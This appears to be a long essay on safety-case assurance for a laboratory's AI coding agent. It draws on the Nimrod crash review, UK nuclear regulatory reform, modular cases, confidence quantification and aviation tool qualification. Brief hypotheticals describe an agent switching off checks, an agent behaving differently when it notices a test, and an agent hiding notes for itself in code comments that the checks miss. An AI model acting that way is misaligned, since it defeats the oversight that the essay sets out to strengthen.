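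The slowest of the three rates for code probably suits the laboratory best, because a training pipeline has many connected parts and a fault in it could reach every later model. Even at that rate, a determined organisation could read all the code. The transcripts are the larger problem. Five minutes per transcript is an assumption, since there seems to be no measured rate for reading them. They would take about 10 working years at one minute each and 289 working years at half an hour each, which may be more realistic for a long and complicated task.

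One person could read the 400 claims in a few days, but checking every pair for conflicts would take 1,330 hours, at one minute for each of the 79,800 pairs. In practice, an assessor checks the pairs that seem likely to interact, and choosing them requires an understanding of the system.

A large company could afford to pay 48 people to read transcripts for a year. Suppose the agent had switched off a check in 100 of the million transcripts, and readers had a 50 percent chance of noticing each instance. They would find about 50, and the laboratory would almost certainly learn that the agent does this. If the agent had done it only once, the laboratory would have a 50 percent chance of finding out. Even that may be optimistic, because the 50 percent figure comes from short programs that all contained planted issues, and someone who has read 5,000 harmless transcripts in a row may well be less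 alert.

A person who knows what the system is for and reads every item may notice something odd that nobody thought to test for, such as an agent that always behaves well but keeps mentioning that it is in a test. Full reading also leaves no unread items that could contain faults, though the reader will still miss some.

Reading can also produce understanding, but only if the same few people read everything. A team that has read all of a small case can explain it to the decision-maker and notice when one claim contradicts another. If 48 people divide the transcripts among them, each can vouch for about 21,000, and none has read them all.

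## The Nimrod and British nuclear safety cases that outgrew their readers

Long before AI, British organisations were approving safety cases that their reviewers had not read. The best-documented example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. In 2025 a government review also found that safety cases for nuclear sites had become too long and complicated, and the nuclear regulator spent much of 2026 rewriting its guidance in response.

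### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air during a mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later, the crew had warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, according to the aviation consultancy Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. They turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded within minutes, killing all fourteen people on board.

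Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the independent review that followed, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot duct in a bay low in the fuselage. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no automatic fire suppression. The danger had built up over twenty years, as engineers fitted the original hot duct in about 1969, added another for a cooling system in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

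The safety case should have caught this. New regulations made such cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, and work on the Nimrod's case ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The case cost about £400,000.

BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "open", or unresolved, and 30 percent "unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was in both groups. Many of the open hazards carried only a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

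The project team and QinetiQ both signed off the work, although QinetiQ's staff had not read any of the BAE Systems reports and the project team had not read them carefully. The team had also put a relatively junior person in charge of the task and had failed to appoint a proper independent auditor. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that they signed off the work during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

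The project team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable". Haddon-Cave judged that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

### Unreadable or unread

The Nimrod case was long, but probably not too long to read. The only available page count seems to be from a pilots' forum, where a contributor called Ed, relying partly on hearsay, put it at almost 2,000 sides of A4. If that is right, one person reading at five minutes a side would have needed about 170 hours, or roughly five working weeks. A reader could also have discovered that 40 percent of the hazards were open by counting them in the hazard list, without having to follow a difficult argument.

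The people responsible for reviewing the Nimrod safety case mostly did not try to understand it. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to complete. The reviewers also had other work. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes a defence logistics organisation ordered to cut its output costs by 20 percent in five years while it supported wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The leader of the Nimrod team gave the safety case less attention than it needed, and felt abandoned when the Ministry removed a tier of senior supervision above him. Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained the failures but did not think they excused them.

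ONR reminds its inspectors that the full Nimrod safety case was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton. Anyone who had to travel to another company's office to read a long, dull document had good reason to accept a presentation instead. The engineers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

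Reading the safety case would not have been enough for H73, however, because the project team did eventually consider that hazard and still misjudged it. To judge it correctly, they needed to know how an ageing aircraft behaved, including the Nimrods' history of fuel leaks and the rupture of a hot duct on another Nimrod in November 2004. A clearer document would have helped only if the people writing it had found and included these facts. The accident is therefore weak evidence that a safety case can become too complex for anyone to understand. It is much better evidence that signing a safety case does not show that the signatory has read it, let alone understood it.

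### The complaint that safety cases become paperwork

Haddon-Cave also looked at military safety cases in general and listed twelve common shortcomings, which ONR reprints in its 2026 guide for nuclear inspectors.

| Shortcoming | The complaint |
|---|---|
| Length | Reports are repetitive and full of impenetrable detail, often to justify an invoice |
| Language | Readers cannot follow the wording |
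| Priorities | Trivial hazards get as much attention as catastrophic ones |
| Archaeology | For old equipment, authors dig up decades of design paperwork and do little else |
| Outsourcing | Consultants write the case, sometimes without ever having seen the equipment |
| Operators | The people who use and maintain the equipment have too little say |
| Proportion | The case costs far more than the risk justifies |
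| Age | Authors describe the equipment as designed and ignore its deterioration |
| Compliance | Authors fill in a standard format because the rules require a case |
| Audits | Auditors check the process and not the substance |
| Assumed safety | Authors argue that the equipment is safe instead of asking how it might be unsafe |
| Neglect | The finished case sits on a shelf |

An editor could fix the length, the language and perhaps the priorities. Most of the other problems come from who writes the case and why, so even a short, clear case could have them.

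Lord Cullen had already heard many of these complaints at his inquiry into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. An assistant chief inspector of railways told him that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was completely ineffective. A former inspector said that auditors followed paper trails when they should have been checking what happened in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

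In an article that Haddon-Cave recommends, the York engineer Tim Kelly warned about organisations whose real aim is to produce a document. He also thought that elaborate coloured diagrams could make their authors and readers overconfident. Haddon-Cave had seen Goal Structuring Notation diagrams that were yards long.

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable and wanted the Ministry to keep them. He recommended bringing them in-house, giving front-line staff a major role, and making them succinct and easy to understand. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming that a system was safe. The name did not catch on, and the Military Aviation Authority, formed in April 2010 after the review, still publishes a manual of air system safety cases.

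### The nuclear reset

Sixteen years after the Nimrod report, a government taskforce made similar complaints about nuclear safety cases. The taskforce, chaired by John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, mainly aimed to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper without making them less safe. Fingleton (2025) wrote in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that dutyholders, the organisations legally responsible for nuclear sites, should produce safety cases for their own use, to show that they understand their plant. He wanted cases to stop being a "paper exercise for regulatory approval".

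In Recommendation 5, he asks dutyholders and regulators to shorten safety cases overall and remove duplication. Site leaders should agree early with regulators that simplicity is a shared aim, and the staff closest to the hazards should lead the removal of redundant checks. Regulators should challenge complexity when a dutyholder adds it. In an article that nuclear-news reposted as *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), ONR summarised the taskforce as finding that cases had grown in volume and complexity. But neither the recommendation nor its supporting paragraphs give a typical length, a typical cost or a target, which will make it hard to tell whether the reset has worked.

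Fingleton also objected to repeated technical reviews in the defence nuclear sector, which uses a "three lines of defence" model. The first line manages a risk, the second oversees the first, and the third provides independent assurance. He found that the second and third lines were re-examining technical detail because they undervalued the controls at Rolls-Royce, the sector's technical authority. He proposed that the first line do most of the technical review, the second check the process and look closely only at high-risk areas, and the third check that management and governance arrangements work.

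This would save effort, but it is hard to reconcile with the Nimrod review, which criticised auditors for checking process rather than substance. A third line that checked governance in 2004 might have found a signed handover and been satisfied. Targeting high-risk areas also requires somebody to have identified them, and H73 was at first unclassified and then rated "tolerable". A second technical review does not necessarily duplicate the first, since the two reviewers in Greenwell and colleagues' study of published safety cases found largely different faults. However, the Nimrod case had two sets of reviewers and neither read it properly. Adding reviewers may make each one less careful if they all assume that somebody else has checked.

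The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026. In June, ONR replaced two guides for inspectors, TAG-050 and TAG-051, with a single guide, TAG-001. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* describes this as part of making safety cases practical documents again, which dutyholders use to run their sites. Under the new guide, a safety case should also disclose where its authors used AI, for example to draft text, compile arguments or carry out safety analysis. The dutyholder must oversee that work and make sure it is fit for purpose.

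In July ONR began consulting on a full revision of its Safety Assessment Principles, the framework its inspectors use to judge safety cases. ONR (2026) reports that it cut the principles' word count significantly, with some AI help in drafting, and tied the expected depth of a justification more clearly to the level of risk.

Changing the numerical benchmarks that inspectors use may do more to shorten safety cases than any advice about writing. ONR proposes "regulatory focus levels", below which inspectors should not ask for further safety improvements. For a member of the public near a site in normal operation, the level would be 0.1 millisieverts of radiation a year. The old benchmark was 0.02, and inspectors did not treat meeting it as automatically enough. Fingleton gives the average person's exposure in Britain as about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural background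 radiation and medical procedures. Where doses fall below the new level, dutyholders should have less to argue about with their inspectors, and so less to write.

The consultation closed on 18 September. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles consultation 2026* (2026) gives December 2026 as the target for the final version, which does not seem to have appeared by the start of that month. The wider programme has moved slowly. By the end of September, the Centre for British Progress found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, according to *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026). It is too early to know whether dutyholders are writing shorter cases, or whether they understand their plants better as a result.

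ONR told the Chancellor in September that the revised guidance would produce clearer and more proportionate arguments without compromising standards (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue that the government's deregulation rests on assumption and plays down safety risks (*UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy*, reposted by nuclear-news, 2026). Their criticism is about nuclear policy in general, but it is a reason to watch what dutyholders remove when they shorten a case, because a government that wants reactors sooner has an interest in shorter cases even if they are no easier to understand.

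### What a shorter case leaves out

Assessors have a practical reason to worry about shortening safety cases, because they cannot challenge a conclusion without the reasons and test results behind it, as with the figure for the winch brake. The shortest version of the Nimrod case was presumably the handover presentation, and it was the version that misled people.

Lord Cullen's Ladbroke Grove report gave the usual reply, that a safety case need not contain the detailed assessment of every risk as long as it identifies the methods used and shows where to find the details. ONR's guide describes a similar layered arrangement, in which a short overall report leads to more detailed reports on particular facilities or subjects, and those lead to the calculations and records. Inspectors are to judge the case on all the available information, wherever the dutyholder has put it, so a shorter top document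 need not leave them with less to examine.

This is a good answer if the lower layers are easy to reach and somebody reads them. It also depends on what the summary includes, because the people who want the system approved usually write it. Requiring the summary to list every unresolved hazard would help and would take little effort. For the Nimrod, one sentence stating that 40 percent of the hazards were still open would have given the signatories more information than the presentation did.

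Shortening works best when much of a safety case is padding, as Haddon-Cave thought it often was. It would help the laboratory with the AI coding agent much less. Its safety team could write an excellent ten-page report and move the million transcripts to the bottom layer, but the transcripts are the evidence, so the assessor would still have just as many to check.

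## Dividing a case so that each part has someone who understands it

When a case is too big for one reader, engineers usually split it. Each specialist learns one part thoroughly, and the people who decide read summaries of the specialists' conclusions. The laboratory could divide its 400 claims among 20 specialists, 20 each. Whether anyone then understands the case depends on how the parts fit together and how much doubt remains in each.

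### How a modular safety case works

A modular safety case consists of several smaller cases, called modules, and an argument that joins them. The idea resembles a practice in software, where a programmer can use a component without reading its code as long as the component does what its interface promises. The laboratory could build one in four steps:

1. The author of each module publishes the claims that other modules may rely on. The team that runs the agent's computing environment might offer the claim that the agent cannot reach the internet. The supporting argument and evidence stay inside the module.
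2. The author lists what the module takes for granted about the others. The security team might assume that the agent downloads security updates every week.
3. Where one module needs a claim that another provides, the two teams write a contract, which records the claim, the need it meets and the conditions under which it holds.
4. The author of the top-level argument shows that the published claims, taken together, make the agent safe to use for this work.

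The third step would expose the conflict described earlier between the claim that assumed no network access and the claim that relied on downloads. The security team would look for a module to support its assumption and find that the environment team had published the opposite, without either team having to read the other's evidence.

Contracts also make changes easier to review. Inge and colleagues explain that when engineers replace part of a warship, they can check whether the new part's case supports the ship's case in the same way the old part's case did. If it does, they can leave the other modules alone. This would help a laboratory that expects to replace its agent with a newer model.

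Division also leaves an assessor with 190 pairs of modules to compare instead of 79,800 pairs of claims. If two specialists spent an hour together on each pair of modules, they would need 380 person-hours, but they would compare only the published content of each module.

### What each summary lets its reader check

The Ministry of Defence's guidance on Defence Standard 00-056 uses a winch to explain why different readers need different summaries. The manufacturer knows how much the winch can lift and that it can jam or trap hands, but may not know what the navy will use it for. The engineers who fit it to a lifeboat system do know, and may decide that it needs a guard. They need the manufacturer's list of hazards and limits more than its opinion on whether the winch is safe.

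| Layer | Main reader | What the reader can check | What the reader cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information set | Analysts and auditors | Whether a figure follows from the tests and calculations | How all the material adds up to an argument |
| Information set safety summary | Engineers fitting the product into a larger system | Whether its hazards, failure modes and limits suit that system | Most of the underlying data |
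| Safety case report | The accountable people acquiring the system | Whether the argument is coherent and cites suitable evidence | Whether the evidence really supports what the authors conclude from it |
| Command summary | The commanding officer or manager | Whether the planned operation stays within the limits | Most of the reasons for those limits |

A higher layer sometimes needs material that the one below leaves out. The summary for engineers should include low-risk hazards that the safety case report omits, and hazards of functions that nobody currently uses, because either could matter in a different system.

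Under the guidance, commanding officers need not receive the full safety case or even the full report. But they can check whether the case's assumptions are true today, which an assessor in an office can't. If the case assumes a trained crew of six and two are ill, the commander will know. The command summary should therefore record all the case's assumptions. That is practical for a winch, but a list of every assumption behind 400 claims might be too long for a commander to use.

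### Interactions and lost assumptions

Some hazards arise between modules, as they do between the components of a warship, so no specialist is responsible for them. Inge and colleagues describe a draft international standard, IEC 63187, that lets a team pass a safety objective upwards when it cannot manage a hazard within its own component.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when nobody reviews a function as a whole. The aircraft's anti-stall system, MCAS, was later tied to two crashes that killed 346 people. An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, examined how the US Federal Aviation Administration had approved the system. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the certification documents, according to Reuters. This failure of aircraft certification did not test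 modular safety cases, so it is no evidence about how well contracts work. A contract might have helped, but only if somebody had recognised the interaction and written it down.

Other problems arise when people pass a conclusion up a layer without its conditions. Suppose the laboratory's scoring team finds that its program scores 98 percent of English transcripts correctly. The module's summary reports 98 percent accuracy but omits the restriction to English, and whoever writes the top-level argument applies the figure to every transcript, including the Chinese ones. The figure is correct for English transcripts, but it doesn't support the top-level claim about all transcripts.

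Inge and colleagues warn of a similar loss in naval cases. If nobody records how a sub-system contributes to the ship's safety, engineers may later replace it without knowing which of its properties mattered.

### How small doubts add up

Suppose all 400 claims must be true for the agent to be safe, and the specialists are 99.9 percent certain of each. Suppose also that their doubts are independent, so that learning one claim is false would not change anyone's opinion of the others. Their confidence that all 400 claims are true should then be 0.999 to the 400th power, or about 67 percent.

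If a case depends on 400 claims, each held with 99.9 percent confidence, the confidence that all of them are true could be as low as 60 percent. This happens if no two claims could be false together, because their 0.1 percent chances of being false then add up to 40 percent. The joint confidence could be as high as 99.9 percent if all the doubts have a single cause, such as a fault in the scoring program that would falsify every claim at once. These limits are known as Fréchet bounds, and nobody can narrow them without knowing how the doubts are related.

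Each specialist has 20 claims and can be about 98 percent confident that all of them are true, so none of the specialists would see the problem. The doubt becomes serious only when someone combines the 20 modules. To reach 95 percent confidence in the whole case, the specialists would need about 99.987 percent confidence in each claim, or about one chance in 8,000 of being wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports the same difficulty on a much smaller scale, where 95 percent confidence in a fragment with seven components required 99.3 percent confidence in each.

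For 400 claims, the lower bound falls to zero, and so becomes useless, once the average confidence is 99.75 percent or less. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which deals with AI systems built from several components, treats this as a dilemma, because assuming independence can give a figure that is too high, while assuming nothing gives one that is correct but uninformative. The paper's solution is to measure how often the components succeed together. That is possible for software that runs thousands of times, but a claim such as "the list of hazards is complete" has no repeated trials for the laboratory to count.

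### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who proposed Assurance 2.0, have developed a stricter way of building arguments and a way of calculating confidence in them. Their *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) gives someone writing a case five basic kinds of step. The writer can make a vague claim precise, replace a claim about one thing with a claim about another (such as a design and the code that implements it), split a claim into parts, calculate a result, or bring in evidence.

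A step can also have a "sideclaim", which states the conditions under which the reasoning holds. If an author splits a safety claim by hazard, the sideclaim is that the list includes every hazard and that the argument covers hazards in combination as well as singly. Bloomfield and Rushby require the subclaims and the sideclaim to together imply the claim above them, because a step whose premises only suggest its conclusion has a gap that could hide a fault. They stop work on a case when it is "indefeasible", meaning they are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision.

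Sideclaims are useful in a divided case because they state how the parts interact, and someone has to defend those statements. Assessors can also review a subcase separately and then rely on its conclusion, as mathematicians rely on a lemma they have already proved.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to calculate confidence by multiplying the confidence in each subclaim or by adding up the doubts. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), a report they released more widely in March 2026, they no longer recommend either method for general use. Both give a very low figure for the top claim of almost any large case, and take little account of how the argument works. In their new method, they first ask why a claim has several subclaims. Their example has three subclaims, with confidences of 90, 85 and 80 percent.

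| How the subclaims support the claim above | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and nobody knows how the doubts are related | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 100% | 55% |
| All must be true, and the doubts are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, using 89% and 95% for the later two if the earlier ones hold | 76.1% |
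| They cover separate parts of the risk, weighted 50, 30 and 20% | Take the weighted average | 86.5% |
| They address the same concerns and overlap completely | Take the highest confidence | 90% |
| They address the same concerns in independent ways | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 100% | 99.7% |

The assessor then multiplies the result by the confidence in the sideclaim, if there is one.

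An assessor can choose the right row only by understanding how the parts of the argument relate. If the laboratory's 400 claims cover equal and separate parts of the risk, the weighted average is 99.9 percent. If the argument needs every claim to be true, the probability that they all are could be as low as 60 percent. The average is the estimated probability that the agent will cope with one hazard drawn from the list. An agent that works for a year may meet many hazards, so the executive probably needs to know whether all the claims are true.

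The last row is the most tempting because two moderately good pieces of evidence seem to produce near-certainty. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, software testing gives 95 percent confidence and automated code analysis gives 90 percent, which together yield 99.5 percent if they are independent. If confidence in their independence is only 90 percent, multiplying by it lowers the result to 89.5 percent. That is less than testing gives alone, so the multiplication is too harsh here, and an assessor would do better to keep the 95 percent. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, requires evidence for any assumption of independence. Two safeguards that fail 10 percent and 20 percent of the time fail together 2 percent of the time if they are independent, but up to 10 percent if they are not.

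Bloomfield and Rushby also show how doubt about a case affects the estimate of risk:

overall risk = (confidence in the case × risk if it is right) + (doubt about the case × risk if it is wrong)

Suppose the yearly chance of a serious accident is one in a million if the laboratory's case is right and one in a hundred if it is wrong. With 95 percent confidence in the case, the overall chance is about one in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the case is wrong.

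Doubts accumulate even if nobody quantifies them. Bloomfield and Rushby let a team accept minor doubts, such as analysis-tool warnings that a person has reviewed, but the team must watch the total, since ten might be acceptable when a hundred would not be. If each of the laboratory's 20 specialists accepted five, the case would contain a hundred doubts even though every module looked fine.

### The case against the numbers

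In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) at NASA examined twelve earlier techniques and found implausible results from nine of them. In one example, a system had 21 hazards. When they made the evidence for one hazard very poor, the score for the top claim fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, because the good evidence for the others hid the problem. The score also depended on how the author had divided up the hazards. When they then relabelled nineteen of the well-controlled hazards as one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the score fell to 0.079.

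Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors using their method check the logic first, and would reject a claim with such poor evidence before calculating anything. They also consider the boundary problem contrived, because someone who splits a test campaign into ten smaller ones should have less confidence in each.

The reply works against these examples, but it depends on human reviewers understanding each claim well enough to reject it if it is false. If one of the laboratory's 400 claims were false and its specialist wrongly gave it 99.9 percent, the calculation could not reveal the mistake. Even a correct rating of zero would lower an equally weighted average only to 99.65 percent.

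Graydon and Holloway's complaint about the inputs is harder to answer. They found no trustworthy source for the probabilities that experts must supply, and worried that people would trust precise-looking results too much. One technique needed nine probabilities per reasoning step, or 3,600 for an argument with 400 steps. Graydon and Holloway proposed checking whether different people get similar figures for the same argument, and whether systems with lower figures have more accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby offer derivations and worked examples, but no such test.

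Practitioners share some of these doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that participants in Diemert, Shortt and Weber's *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) doubted that anyone could reduce a nuanced assessment to a number. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes separate values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Separate values would distinguish a claim with little evidence from one with strong evidence on both sides, though they would still come largely from opinion.

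Bloomfield and Rushby mainly want to use the numbers to compare arguments and decide where more work is worthwhile, which is easier to defend than approving a system because it scored 95 percent. Rough numbers can also show that a case is too weak. If the laboratory's specialists were only 99 percent sure of each claim and their doubts were independent, their confidence that all the claims were true would be under 2 percent, and no plausible correction to the inputs would raise it to an acceptable level.

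### Whether anyone understands the whole

In a well-made modular case, the author of the top-level argument understands how the parts fit together and can explain why the agent is safe if the modules' claims hold. Each specialist can explain why the claims of one module hold. Between them they could answer most of an assessor's questions. The executive would rely on their understanding, which can be reasonable if the grounds for doing so are recorded.

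But a group can have all the facts it needs without anyone drawing the conclusion. Suppose the scoring specialist knows that the scoring program ignores comments in the agent's code, and the specialist in the agent's behaviour knows that the agent leaves notes for itself in comments. Neither fact seems important enough to publish in a contract. Someone who knew both would realise that the agent can pass information between tasks through comments, which no check covers. The laboratory could improve its chances of catching this by having assessors read neighbouring modules in full, or by moving specialists between modules, though either would take up some of the time saved by dividing the case.

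Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) require "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, its hazards and how its developers have dealt with them. They write mainly about conventional systems such as aircraft controls, whose designers can usually explain each part. At the laboratory, the specialist in the agent's behaviour may understand the tests and their results without knowing why the model behaves as it does. If the laboratory divided that module among ten more people, each would have fewer transcripts to read, but none would be closer to explaining the model's behaviour.

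## Qualifying a tool instead of reviewing its output

Dividing a case spreads the reading among more people, but somebody still has to read every part. Engineers who write software for aircraft can avoid some of this reading through tool qualification, which means examining a program thoroughly once to show that it is dependable enough for people to use its output without checking it in full. If the laboratory could qualify the model that wrote its 300,000 lines of code, nobody would need to spend 17,600 person-hours inspecting them.

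### When a tool needs qualification

The main guidance on airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in December 2011 with DO-330, a companion document on tools. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA accepts the two documents as one way to meet American airworthiness rules. DO-178C lists objectives, such as showing that the source code complies with the detailed design. The company seeking approval meets each objective through reviews, analyses or tests.

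A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates one of these activities and nobody verifies its output. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for the two documents, explains that a code generator needs no qualification if engineers verify the code independently of the generator. Compilers usually need no qualification either, because tests of the finished software check the compiled code.

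DO-178C, as quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, requires a tool to provide "confidence at least equivalent to that of the processes" it replaces, so the tool doesn't have to be perfect. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers working alone typically missed half the planted issues, so a fairly poor tool might match one human review. But DO-178C relies on several successive checks, and a tool that replaced two of them would have to match what both catch together.

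### The five qualification levels

The effort required to qualify a tool depends on what an error in the tool could do and on how critical the software is. A failure of level A software could cause a catastrophic accident, while a failure of level D software would have minor effects. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, sets out the tool qualification levels (TQLs) as follows, with TQL-1 the most demanding.

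| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: insert an error, because its output becomes part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: miss an error, when engineers also use its results to drop or reduce other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: miss an error, with no effect on other checks | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

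Criterion 2 is the least obvious. Suppose an analysis tool shows that no calculation in a program can produce a number too large for the memory set aside for it. If engineers use this result only to replace their own search for such overflows, criterion 3 applies. If they also use it to justify leaving out some tests, criterion 2 applies, because a mistake in the tool would then remove two chances to catch an overflow. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, describes this use of a tool as removing one of the filters on which DO-178C relies.

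A TQL-1 tool has to meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software. Most tools are at TQL-5, which requires no evidence about how the tool was developed. Aviation engineers may therefore rely on a tool whose workings they have never examined, even for level A software, as long as it cannot insert errors, only miss them.

### What the applicant has to produce

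At every level, the tool's user writes operational requirements, which describe what the project needs the tool to do and where it will run. Someone reviews these requirements for completeness, and the user tests the tool in the setting where the project will use it. The user also keeps the tool's version under configuration control, so that a developer can't switch to another by accident. Finally, the user checks whether any of the tool's known problems limit its use, which Pothon concedes may be difficult without information from the vendor.

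From TQL-4 upwards, the tool's developer must also describe every function of the tool, including those the project doesn't need, and verify that the tool matches that description. The requirements should state how the tool could fail and how it will respond, so that it stops with an error message instead of producing wrong output. The Forum for Aeronautical Software confirms in another paper that any program used to build or test the tool may also need qualification if nobody verified that program's output.

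Qualification covers one version of a tool on one project. A later project can reuse the evidence if the version, the requirements and the operating environment stay the same and the required qualification level is no higher. If the tool changes, engineers have to work out what to verify again, which is awkward for software that changes often. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a research tool that searches programs for faults, warns that each release that changes the tool's capabilities may require requalification.

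ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, classifies tools differently. The user first rates the tool's impact, which is whether a malfunction could introduce a safety-related error or fail to detect one. If it could, the user estimates how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch the error. The two ratings give a tool confidence level from 1 to 3, and level 1 requires no qualification. A carmaker can therefore avoid qualifying a code generator by checking its output well enough.

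IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts tools by their role. A class T1 tool, such as a text editor for requirements, contributes nothing to the running program. A T2 tool, such as one that measures test coverage, can miss a fault but can't create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, contributes to the running program. A language model that writes code would belong in T3 and, in aviation, fall under criterion 1.

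### What a qualified code generator replaces

Qualifying a tool can spare reviewers a lot of reading, as SCADE Suite from the software company Ansys shows. Engineers draw the software's logic as a diagram, called a model, in a language with precise rules, and a generator called KCG turns the model into code, usually in C. According to Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* (2025), the model completely defines how the code should behave, and no generator setting can change that behaviour. Ansys supplies the evidence needed to qualify KCG at TQL-1.

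Ansys' *Efficient Verification of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* goes through the DO-178C objectives one by one. The main results are these:

| Question about the software | What engineers do when they use KCG |
|---|---|
| Are the written requirements right? | Review them, as for any software |
| Does the model meet the requirements? | Review the model, simulate it, and check that the simulations exercise all of it |
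| Does the code match the model? | Drop the review, except where the model connects to hand-written code |
| Can people trace the code to the model? | Drop the review |
| Will the program finish in time and avoid overflows? | Analyse it |
| Did the compiled parts link and load correctly? | Analyse the results |
| Does the compiled program meet the requirements on the real hardware? | Test it |

Suppose the requirement is to sound an alarm if the aircraft is flying too slowly or its nose is too high. If an engineer draws "and" instead of "or" in the model, the generated code will contain the same mistake. KCG's qualification gives confidence only in the translation, which Pothon sums up as "What is in the model is in the code". The engineers still have to find the mistake by reviewing the model or testing it against the written requirement.

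They are also not allowed to edit the generated code, as Ansys' *Efficient Verification of Safe Space Software with ECSS-E-ST-40C and ECSS-Q-ST-80C* makes clear for space projects. If they edited it, part of the code would no longer come from the qualified tool.

Ansys estimates that level A software costs at least 3.5 times as much as software with no safety role, and 1.75 times as much with SCADE. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but a large saving is plausible because KCG replaces reviews that engineers would otherwise repeat for every version of the code. The approach suits control logic better than hardware drivers, which engineers usually still write by hand.

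### A compiler with a proof

KCG's output still has to pass through a compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions. Most compilers are unqualified, so engineers depend on testing to catch translation errors. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria developed CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its translation is correct. The proof shows that if CompCert compiles a C program whose behaviour the language defines, the resulting instructions behave in a way that the source code allows. A proof checker has verified each step.

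Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested this approach in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They wrote a program that generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. A disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

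CompCert's faults were in different places from those of its rivals. Six wrong-code bugs were in the first stage of processing the C program, which the proof did not yet cover. In two other cases, CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for the space the processor allows. The proof was correct for the description of the processor it used, but that description omitted the size limit. The assembler, the next program in the chain, caught the error. Yang and colleagues then used about six years of processor time to test CompCert's latest development version and found no wrong code.

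These results are fifteen years old and don't describe today's compilers, but they show that a proof can remove nearly all the faults in the part it covers, and that the remaining faults may be in the specification. Someone who knew the processor could have read its description and noticed the missing limit without understanding CompCert's proof.

### Checking each output

Engineers can also qualify a program that checks a generator's output instead of qualifying the generator itself. Pothon's *Dissimilar tools* explains that the generator needs no qualification if reviews, analyses and other tools together verify everything required of its output. A checker is usually cheaper to qualify than a generator because it can miss an error but can't insert one, so TQL-5 or TQL-4 is enough. MathWorks (2018) includes such a checker in its aviation software workflow and says that, once qualified, it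 reduces manual code review just as a qualified generator would.

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A compiler must choose which values to keep in the processor's few fast storage slots, and good choices require a complicated search. CompCert leaves the search to a program that hasn't been proved correct. A simpler checker, which has been proved correct, then rejects any arrangement that would make the compiled program use one value in place of another.

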